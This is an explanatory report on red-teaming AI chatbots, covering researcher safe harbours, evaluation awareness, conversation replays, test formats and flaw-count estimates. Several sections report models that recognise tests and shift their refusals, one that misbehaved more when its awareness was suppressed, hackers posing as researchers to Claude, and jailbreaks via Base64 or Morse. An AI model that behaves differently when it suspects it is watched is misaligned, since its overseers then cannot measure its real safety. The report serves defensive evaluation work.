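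The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys to the service. Alternatively, it could enforce its rules as usual, offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal, and reinstate those who acted in good faith.

For tests of detection, letting researchers appeal bans works much better than giving them special keys. If a researcher's key exempts her from moderation, she can't find out whether moderation works, and if investigators recognise the key, they know she is a tester. With an appeal, investigators can treat her like any other user, and a ban counts as a test result. However, she has to risk her account and trust the company to restore it.

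The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers, as the GTG-1002 hackers did when they told Claude that they worked for security firms. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of the person's conduct, and that anyone who had sold a jailbreak or failed to disclose it would get none. A later review works well for lawsuits, which also come after the fact. It is less helpful to an investigator who has to decide the same day whether to close an account. She should probably close it, since any mistake can be corrected on appeal.

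Companies offer researchers some protection. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat unclear. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws through its bug bounty. But protection for security research doesn't necessarily cover someone who shows that a chatbot helps with fraud, because this doesn't involve breaking into a system. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged protections for security researchers while AI safety researchers had none.

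On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise AI testing and protect the people who do it. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it. In *Safe Harbor*, which explains its related standard for security research, HackerOne excludes extortion and asks researchers to clarify borderline cases before they proceed. An undercover tester who does so reveals the test to the company being tested, though not necessarily to its investigators.

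US law has changed less than company policy. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and prosecutors are not bound by a company's promise not to sue. Neither the policy nor such a promise makes it legal to generate material that is a crime to create, such as some sexual images. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide separate protection for testers who have to check whether a model will produce it.

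## When the model can tell it is being tested

A company can keep a test secret from its investigators by limiting who hears about it. Keeping it secret from the model is a separate problem that doesn't arise in network security, where a server runs a tester's command exactly as it would run a criminal's. A language model's answer depends on everything in the conversation, including any signs of a test, so it might refuse a tester and help a criminal who asks for the same thing, or the reverse.

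Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than in ordinary use. The term does not imply that the model is conscious or that it answers differently when it recognises a test.

### Measuring awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness from what a model writes or from its internal activity. The most direct method is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show a model a transcript and ask it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

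Asking a model if it is being tested can't show whether it would have considered the question unprompted. The question may also make the model more suspicious, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether models answer it honestly.

The alternative is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". This method misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Outsiders can also read only part of the reasoning of most commercial models, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

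The two methods can give very different results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried both on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In tests of whether the model would scheme, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of the transcripts as tests when asked, but the model had written about being tested in only 26.8% of them. In tests of whether it would cheat on its tasks, the figures were 100% and 1.2%.

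Researchers measure a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

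In all six open models studied, the best probe distinguished real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote, with every correlation below 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use one on a closed model. It may also detect the wrong thing. If every test in the sample is a multiple-choice quiz, a probe that detects multiple-choice quizzes will score very well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Devbunova which found that standard probes mostly track a prompt's format.

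### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell when they are being tested. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each as a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

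*EvalDetectBench* updates this with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies outscored its predecessors. The sample's composition affects these scores because every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. Including many Claude conversations among the real ones therefore makes tests look easier to spot.

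Smaller models are worse at recognizing tests. Of the 37 open models that Nayan and colleagues tested on 500 of Needham's chats, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

Much of this apparent skill depends on format. Nayan and colleagues also varied the format and purpose of prompts independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test requests were casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. This is encouraging for red teams, which can easily change the format of their requests. But if a model answers exam-style questions differently, the results of an exam-style test will still be distorted, even if the model can't recognise any other kind of test.

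Companies have also reported evaluation awareness in their own tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. It adds that Mythos, a later Anthropic model, behaved as if it had recognised a test, though its reasoning showed no sign of this. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to formally assess a model's alignment because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

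These rates depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour accordingly* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), which measured awareness only as a secondary check, 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition.

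### Does recognition change refusals?

The most useful experiments on jailbreaks and misuse would measure whether recognising a test changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. Few such experiments exist. Most use open models, and their results conflict.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they most often led the model to write about being tested. A second model sorted the runs by the content of the reasoning.

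| What the reasoning said | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user may be testing the model's abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user may be testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If written suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised refusals by 10 points, on requests chosen because they aroused the most suspicion. It may have caused less, because a request for bomb instructions could both deserve refusal and look like a safety test. Comparing runs on the same requests reduces this problem, and the gap remained. The model complied in 57.3% of the runs that mentioned a test of its abilities and in 25.2% of those that mentioned a test of its safety.

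To check for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning and let it continue. Results differed by up to 21.9 points depending on the sentence, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind of sentence increased refusals, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. The researchers also cut the reasoning off just before the model mentioned a test, but the model soon wrote something similar in 66% of the new continuations.

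This suggests that the written remark may be a symptom of something earlier in the model's processing. Jonnalagadda (2026), a draft technical report, cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing such remarks had only a limited effect on open models. But Zhuang and Aranguri report that in an earlier study of another model, Kimi K2.5, the remark itself did cause the change.

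Other researchers have changed the internal signal directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then wrote less about being tested and misbehaved more. One possible explanation is that it had been behaving well because it recognised the tests.

An experiment that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested can weaken refusal by accident, and so exaggerate how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that some internal components of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, contribute to both awareness and refusal. Suppressing these components reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4% even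 on questions where the model never wrote about a test. The loss of written remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals, and about half came from the components' direct effect on refusal.

Two other experiments found higher safety scores after raising awareness less directly. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025), an AI system with a basic memory was 2.55 times as likely to recognise a test and had a 28.2% higher safety score. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) found higher scores after training three families of models on documents about how evaluations work. Neither change isolates the effect of awareness, since a memory also gives a model other information, and a model may also learn what good behaviour looks like from documents about safety tests.

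### Errors in both directions

A model may refuse more often when it suspects a test, which would lead the company to overestimate its safeguards. It may instead comply because the setting seems unreal, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are.

Nayan and colleagues found that adding a line of context to harmful requests could raise or lower compliance. They had another model judge 19,775 responses from 35 open models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points for one model, Qwen2 7B. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The reduction under grading may therefore have little to do with tests, since any hint that the answer has consequences might produce it.

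A larger comparison tested one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Calling the task hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. A red team that counted only refusals would have reported a much larger safety problem than one that counted harmful answers.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a post about Jonnalagadda's experiments, reports what happened when models were told that safety researchers would review their responses. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the open model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. This phase was exploratory and the report is still a draft, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before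 anyone relies on the numbers. If the result holds up, the same test could overstate the safety of one company's model and understate that of another's.

If a model is less cautious during tests, criminals can also exploit this by pretending to be testers, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. A red team should therefore include false claims of testing among its attacks.

### Secret from staff, obvious to the model

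A model can detect a test only from its training and the text it receives, which includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or tools. Telling the investigators about a test doesn't change whether the model can detect it, so a test can be hidden from the investigators, the model, both, or neither.

| | Conversation looks like a test | Conversation looks like ordinary use |
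|---|---|---|
| **Investigators know** | A developer runs a public list of harmful requests | A developer replays real customers' conversations |
| **Investigators don't know** | Testers paste the same list into secret accounts | Testers use secret accounts to copy a real fraud ring's messages |

Checklists are the easiest tests to recognise because their requests usually arrive with no history or apparent purpose. A collaborative exercise can easily look artificial too, though it doesn't have to. If a tester writes "account 3, attempt 12" at the top of a request so that the investigators can find it in the log, that label also becomes part of the model's input. The testers should keep such labels in their own channel.

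**Emulation** has an advantage if the company still has the attacker's messages. Testers can then copy the family-impersonation ring's spelling mistakes, abrupt changes of subject and complaints about the Portuguese, so the model receives much the same text as it did from the ring. A copy based only on a written profile lacks this advantage because the testers have to invent the conversations.

In a simulation, the testers write everything themselves, and people who spend their days testing chatbots may develop a recognisable style. Prize competitions add other clues, such as invented companies, simulated tools and the same few forbidden goals. But a real attacker's jailbreak can also look artificial when it uses codes or radio plays. If the model would suspect a test in both cases, its suspicion doesn't bias the result. The testers should therefore imitate the attacker they represent, who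 may not look like an ordinary customer.

Outsiders who pose as teenagers or fraudsters have the same problem, because an invented conversation can look fake even on a genuine account. The model can also distort a covert test of the investigators if it recognizes the requests as a test. If it refuses more often as a result, the testers will reword their requests more often and set off more warnings than the ring would have. The company would then overestimate its investigators' chances of catching the ring.

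### Replaying real conversations

The best-measured remedy is to test a new model on conversations that real people had with an older one. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Other models checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving the user.

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real traffic. For six groups of traditional tests, the rate ranged from 98.9% to 100%. Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

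That comparison had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations, which is the easiest case. Before a launch, the earlier replies come from an older model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect text they didn't write, and that style is a major cue. Replays might therefore be easier to recognise before a launch, when a company most needs them.

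The replays also predicted behaviour after launch fairly well. Among forbidden-content categories whose rates changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The largest error was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

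Replaying people's conversations raises a privacy concern because they may not have expected this use. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from software developers, and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect some users, but they also leave out places where misuse might occur. Automatic removal can't be perfect, since someone who describes an unusual illness in a small town may be identifiable without a name.

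Outside testers can't get these logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to have published. With WildChat, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they include little of what people now do with agents.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, a second model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the second model chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

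Replaying recorded conversations is a good way to estimate how often a model fails ordinary users, but a poor way to find out what a determined attacker could get, because the recorded user can't adapt to a refusal. Rare attacks may also be missing. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a million replays.

A red team can still borrow the method by starting from a real conversation and having a tester take over. The family-impersonation ring's old chats would be a good place to start, if the company kept them and its privacy terms allow this use.

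When real conversations aren't available, testers can still invent plausible tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in tests of agents, models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. For example, a fraudster might plausibly ask for forty scam texts to send to parents, but someone who asks for help with a scam text, a nerve agent and a forged passport in the same afternoon is probably a tester, even if the messages contain realistic spelling mistakes.

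A company can also measure how much recognition matters for its own model by sending each harmful request both as a bare test item and inside a realistic conversation, then comparing the refusal rates. Context can affect whether a model refuses for other reasons, so a difference wouldn't prove the model had recognised a test. But if the model refused 90% of the bare requests and 60% of the realistic ones, the company should plan for a 60% refusal rate.

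## Comparing and combining the formats

A developer that can run only one exercise this year will want to know which format finds the most failures, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that ran all three on the same AI system. No AI company appears to have published a covert test of its own investigators either. The nearest evidence comes from an attack on a US government network and from a NIST pilot that compared other kinds of AI test.

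### What a fair comparison would need

To run the experiment itself, the chatbot company could recruit nine teams from one pool of testers and randomly assign three to each format. All nine would attack the same version of the service, with the same goal, hours and inside information. The company would wait to make repairs until the last team had finished, although this would handicap the collaborative teams, who normally test repairs as they go. Each covert team would need a fresh group of investigators, since people who had just caught one team would be watching for the next. Judges who didn't know which team had sent which report would throw out false alarms and duplicates.

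Nine teams is a small sample. Even if the format made no difference, all three collaborative teams would have a one in 20 chance of outscoring all three simulation teams. The formats also differ in more than one way. In Secureworks' versions, a simulation team chooses its own methods and works in secret, while a collaborative team follows a playbook in the open. If the simulation teams won, the company wouldn't know whether secrecy or the freedom to choose methods was the reason. It would have to test the two separately, for example by adding teams that choose their own methods but work with the investigators' knowledge.

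When the company compares which format finds the most failures, it should count failures of the automatic safeguards separately from failures of the staff, which a collaborative exercise is badly placed to find. A collaborative team might report forty weaknesses in the classifiers, while a covert team reports only that nobody reads the alerts at weekends. The company might reasonably care more about the covert team's single finding.

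### Why published results don't settle it

The exercises that companies have already published are a poor basis for comparing how efficient the formats are. UK AISI's experts, working with OpenAI, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. In Anthropic's first bounty, about 183 people chose their own methods and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing the second number of hours by the first would make joint testing look almost 800 times as efficient.

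The format may account for very little of that ratio. UK AISI's testers break safeguards professionally and often have inside information, while the bounty included newcomers. Anthropic asked for detailed answers to ten questions about weapons, whereas OpenAI's requests concerned hacking. Anthropic was also testing an unusually cautious prototype. The hours aren't equivalent either, because the bounty's total comes to about 26 hours per person, and many participants probably spent their first few hours on the same ideas.

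Scoring mistakes can distort a comparison further. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated tool that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the scorer had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple scorers supplied with most such tools recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses.

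Suppose an automated attacker makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed, and an automated scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The scorer would report 330 jailbreaks to the company, but only 45 of them, or 14%, would be real. If a collaborative team read every answer and found 40 jailbreaks, the automated attack would seem to have found eight times as many, although the number of real jailbreaks would be about the same.

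The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw. If a tester gets a forged charity certificate with a request in Base64, again with one in Morse code, and again with one written backwards, the results could count as three flaws or one. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an AI weakness that nobody can fully repair as a class, and each specific attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability. Computer security already has separate catalogues for types of weakness and individual flaws. A red team could report both numbers, so that it wouldn't look productive just for trying the same trick in twenty codes.

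*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more complete scorecard. It measures how many distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities a method finds per unit of time, how many of six threat categories they cover, how severe they are, and how much they differ from known attacks. It also checks whether each attack works in repeated independent trials and has experts audit a sample for false alarms. These measures were designed for automated attackers, but a company could use them for any of the three formats.

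### Estimating what nobody found

A longer list of flaws may mean that a team searched better or that the system had more flaws to find. To tell which, the developer needs an estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two red teams in place of two catches.

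Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a chatbot's safeguards. Team B works separately and finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. Team A has therefore found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, A has found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws the two teams found and *m* is the number they share. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42. With so few shared flaws, this is a rough estimate. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 75 to 145, so there could be fewer than 20 flaws left or more than 80.

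The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If they compare notes, read the same forum or receive the same list of known weaknesses, they will find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. Suppose the true total is still 100, but shared information raises the overlap from 12 flaws to 24. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 different flaws, so the developer would think that four remained when there were 54. Collaborative exercises are especially prone to this error because a developer that wants to save its testers time will give every team the same documents.

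The estimate can be too low even if the two teams never speak, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 80. Each team will find about 26 flaws, both will find about 17 of the same ones, and the formula will give a total of about 40 instead of 100. If one team attacks only the website and the other only the API, however, they may find almost no flaws in common, and the estimate will be far too high.

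The estimate also depends on the counting rule. Two teams will rarely write exactly the same prompt, so counting individual prompts makes the overlap tiny and the estimate enormous. Counting very broad classes, such as "role-play", makes nearly everything overlap, so the search looks almost complete. The judges should settle the rule before they see either list.

The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither team could have found, including harms that the instructions never mentioned, an omission Feffer and colleagues point out. For example, an estimate based on two reports about weapons would not account for the fake charity raffle.

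A developer with only one team can use a related method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats discovering software bugs like discovering species, and uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be a new species. Suppose a bounty receives 200 successful jailbreaks, and 12 of the methods appear only once. The chance that the next successful jailbreak uses a new method is then about 12/200, or 6%. People in prize competitions often reuse whatever has just worked rather than trying methods at random, so a low figure may reflect the prizes more than the safeguards.

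Researchers don't seem to have applied capture–recapture to AI red teaming yet. It would take little effort to try wherever two teams have tested the same version of a product, as long as the developer didn't fix the flaws the first team found before the second team began.

### Planting flaws on purpose

The company can also plant flaws and see how many the testers find. Suppose its engineers secretly add 20 weaknesses to a copy of the service, for instance by making the output classifier ignore Portuguese. The testers find 12 of these, along with 30 real flaws. If they find real flaws at the same 60% rate, there are about 50 real flaws, of which about 20 are still to be found.

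This is capture–recapture with the engineers as the first team. The engineers can keep their list secret, so nothing the testers read or hear will inflate the overlap. However, the planted flaws have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Engineers will tend to plant mistakes they can easily imagine, which testers can easily imagine too, so the method will probably make a search look more thorough than it was. Breaking a filter convincingly is also much easier than giving a model the kind of odd weakness that arises by accident in training.

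An experiment with language models that review code illustrates why planting one flaw is not enough. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models files containing a known number of flaws. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. The paper describes this as a tendency to give up after finding a few. The models are old and were doing a different job, so the percentages don't carry over to a red team. But testers may also stop looking once they have something to report, and a company that planted only one flaw would not notice.

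Planted flaws belong in a private copy of the service, where no real fraudster can use them, but a company can safely plant misuse in the live service, as covert tests do through the testers' accounts. Suppose the company runs 20 small rings of test accounts and its investigators catch eight, or 40%. If they also caught 60 real rings over the same period, there were perhaps 150 real rings in all, and 90 got away. This estimate assumes that the test rings are about as easy to catch as real ones, and it is rough because there are only 20 of them. It would still be more informative than the number of bans, which companies now publish.

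### A covert attack followed by joint work

CISA's 2023 exercise at a large federal organisation, described in a 2024 report, had a covert phase followed by a joint one.

The covert attack showed how far an intruder could get. The red team entered one part of the network through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server, and another part by tricking an employee with a fake message (phishing). It found a former employee's file of passwords on a shared drive. Two powerful accounts had passwords more than eight years old. The team took over the organisation's whole Windows network, then used that network's connections to get into a partner's network. A bug in the team's software once produced 8 GB of traffic in an afternoon, and the organisation's tools didn't classify it as unusual.

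After five months, the security operations centre, which watches the network for attacks, still didn't appear to be investigating. The red team then told the centre's staff about the exercise, and the joint phase began.

The joint work showed why the defenders had missed so much. Their security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but they didn't always check its alerts daily. System administrators had also noticed something odd and spent weeks looking into it, but the security centre never heard about it. Nobody was monitoring one important type of traffic, because the defenders thought their parent organisation was.

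The defenders had also learned to recognise their internal red team's methods, but CISA found that an attacker using different methods got past nearly all of their detection. During the joint phase, CISA's red team withheld details such as the names of its files and machines so that the defenders would learn to recognise suspicious behaviour instead of one team's tools. The defenders' response times for known techniques improved measurably.

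The organisation needed both phases. If it had stopped after the covert attack, its managers might have bought better detection software, even though their existing software was already raising alerts that nobody read. If it had run only the joint exercise, somebody would have been reading the alerts, and the problem might have gone unnoticed.

The case is weaker evidence about which format finds more, because the joint phase came second and drew on five months of evidence from the first, the same red team ran both, and the case covers only one organisation. But an AI company could easily have the same problem. A classifier's correct flag on a fraud ring is useless if it goes to a queue that nobody opens, and an engineer who notices strange traffic may not know which investigator to tell.

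### Fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary use

NIST has compared three kinds of test on the same AI applications, though these were not the three formats discussed here. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, and give accurate travel advice. Spoilers were a harmless stand-in for information that a chatbot should withhold, such as private data or dangerous instructions.

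NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three types of test. Model testing used fixed prompts to confirm what an application could do. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally would. NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, from 0 to 10 (highest risk). The red teaming and field testing scores combine experts' labels with the testers' own impressions, while the model testing scores use only the experts' labels.

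| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming, combined | Red teaming, experts only | Field testing, combined | Field testing, experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.52 | 2.36 | 3.06 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 3.74 | 2.80 | 3.56 |

On the combined scores, red teaming found the most risk in the travel application, field testing in the television application and fixed prompts in the meal application. These results may not be enough to show that no type of test is best and that a developer needs all three.

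The television result doesn't support this conclusion very well. Field testing scored highest there because the users found the application unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, and each of these complaints scored 5 out of 10. The same users' answers about whether it had revealed any spoilers gave a risk score of zero. If only the experts' labels count, red teaming found slightly more risk than field testing in all three applications.

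The meal planner is a more interesting exception, because a fixed list of eight prompts did much better than people trying to cause trouble. The prompts included awkward requests, such as burgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, and another version for someone with coeliac disease. A short list can evidently test an application well if its writer has thought about where the application is likely to fail. But this is one application on one task, and NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, so the result may reflect these eight prompts more than fixed lists in general.

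*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. The pilot illustrates this division of labour. Red teaming can show that a chatbot will write a text impersonating a family member, but field testing is needed to find out how many people ask for one. The pilot provides no evidence about the effects of secrecy, because nobody was defending the applications.

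### Which exercise to run first

Security companies usually recommend starting with an open exercise. Secureworks describes its collaborative exercise as a starting point for finding out whether a client's defences work, and offers the three formats for different stages of a client's development. This order makes sense because covert testers tend to get in through the most basic weakness. If nobody at the chatbot company reads the alerts, a joint exercise in which the teams check what happened to each one should expose this in an afternoon, for less money than a four-week covert test.

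The defenders may learn to recognise the red team instead of attacks, as happened at the federal organisation. The company should therefore hire different testers for the covert test, or at least have the same testers change their methods.

In European finance, tests follow a fixed sequence in the other direction, from covert to joint. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires attack tests on the live systems of important financial firms at least every three years. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) has adopted the TIBER-EU framework for running these tests at the largest banks it supervises. The ECB (2025) notes in its guide that it may change how often a bank must be tested.

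The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is meant for firms with mature defences. A specialist company first studies which attackers threaten the firm, and the red team builds its scenarios from their methods. The red team may combine the methods of several attackers and must invent alternatives when it gets stuck, so the test falls between emulation and simulation. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The control team then tells the defenders about the test, the red team writes its report within four weeks, and the defenders write an account of what they noticed. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two sides must replay it together and hold a further joint exercise on anything left unresolved. This further exercise became mandatory with the 2025 version, according to *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025) by the security company NVISO.

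The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that joint work doesn't replace the covert attack. It suggests going back over five kinds of attacker activity, which would also apply to a chatbot company's test with a fake fraud ring.

| What happened during the attack | Example from the fraud ring | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The logs didn't show it | The ring put its requests in photographs, and the service logged only typed text | Log the text in uploaded pictures |
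| The logs showed it, but nothing detected it | One account asked for forty near-identical texts without triggering a flag | Write a detection rule |
| An alert went off, but staff mishandled it | An investigator took the account for a novelist's | Give investigators better guidance |
| Staff responded, but it didn't work | They banned three accounts, and the ring opened three more | Make it harder for banned users to return |
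| The response worked, but too late | They banned the whole ring after it had its five hundred texts | Review flags sooner |

All five would look the same in a report that recorded only that the ring had reached its goal. Working out which row applies takes both the testers, who know what they did and when, and the investigators, who know what they saw.

Under the guidance, if defenders notice part of the attack, the control team can explain it away with a cover story, such as a routine local test, or pause until the defenders relax. The ECB warns that testers often waste the pause by returning with the same attack the defenders just caught. If the defenders have called the police, the control team should stop the test at once and reveal at least part of it.

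An AI company that adopted this timetable would need to keep its logs much longer than OpenAI's default of 30 days, because the earliest requests could be more than five months old by the time of the replay. The federal organisation in CISA's exercise kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, which made the attack harder to reconstruct.

### Diminishing returns from secrecy

Some security professionals think companies should do less covert testing once they have done it a few times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Team Talk* argues that repeated covert tests can bring diminishing returns, because the red team needs to find only one new way in each time. The defenders close that route, and the next team finds another. Many companies end up having the two sides work together instead.

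The objection is strong if the aim is to find flaws to repair. UK AISI has broken every AI system it has tested, so another covert team getting past a chatbot's safeguards would be unsurprising, and an open exercise would find more flaws for the money. The objection is much weaker if the aim is to measure detection. A fifth covert test can still show whether investigators now notice a ring in two days instead of two weeks, even if the ring gets some of its texts every time. A company can't learn this from joint exercises, which also require defenders to set aside time.

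Cost is also the reason the ECB gives for leaving about three years between tests. That is too long for an AI company, which may replace its main model and most of its classifiers several times in three years. The results of its last covert test could easily apply to a service that no longer exists. It would be better to run a few small rings every few months, with different testers each time, and follow each round with a short replay. Over a year or two, the combined results would give a usable detection rate, though changes to the service in the meantime would make it less precise.

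### Matching the format to the question

A developer can choose a format by working backwards from what it wants to know.

| The developer's question | Suitable test | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Has an update undone an old repair? | Checklist | Keeping every jailbreak that the company has repaired |
| Which of two models resists known attacks better? | Checklist | The same prompts, number of attempts and judge for both |
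| Which layer failed, and does the repair work? | Collaborative exercise | Showing the testers which layer stopped them |
| How long would a well-informed expert need to break the safeguards? | Collaborative exercise | Testers who are new to the system, or an allowance for what they already know |
| Would we catch a ring like the one we banned in the spring? | Covert emulation | Good records of the real ring |
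| Can people misuse the service in ways we haven't thought of? | Simulation, open or covert | A broad goal and testers from varied backgrounds |
| Would our investigators notice an unfamiliar ring, and how soon? | Covert simulation | Several independent rings |
| Why did they miss it? | Covert test followed by a joint replay | Logs that last until the replay |
| How many flaws are left? | Two separate teams, or planted flaws | No shared information, and no repairs between the two searches |
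| How often do ordinary users run into a failure? | Field testing or replayed conversations | A representative sample of users |
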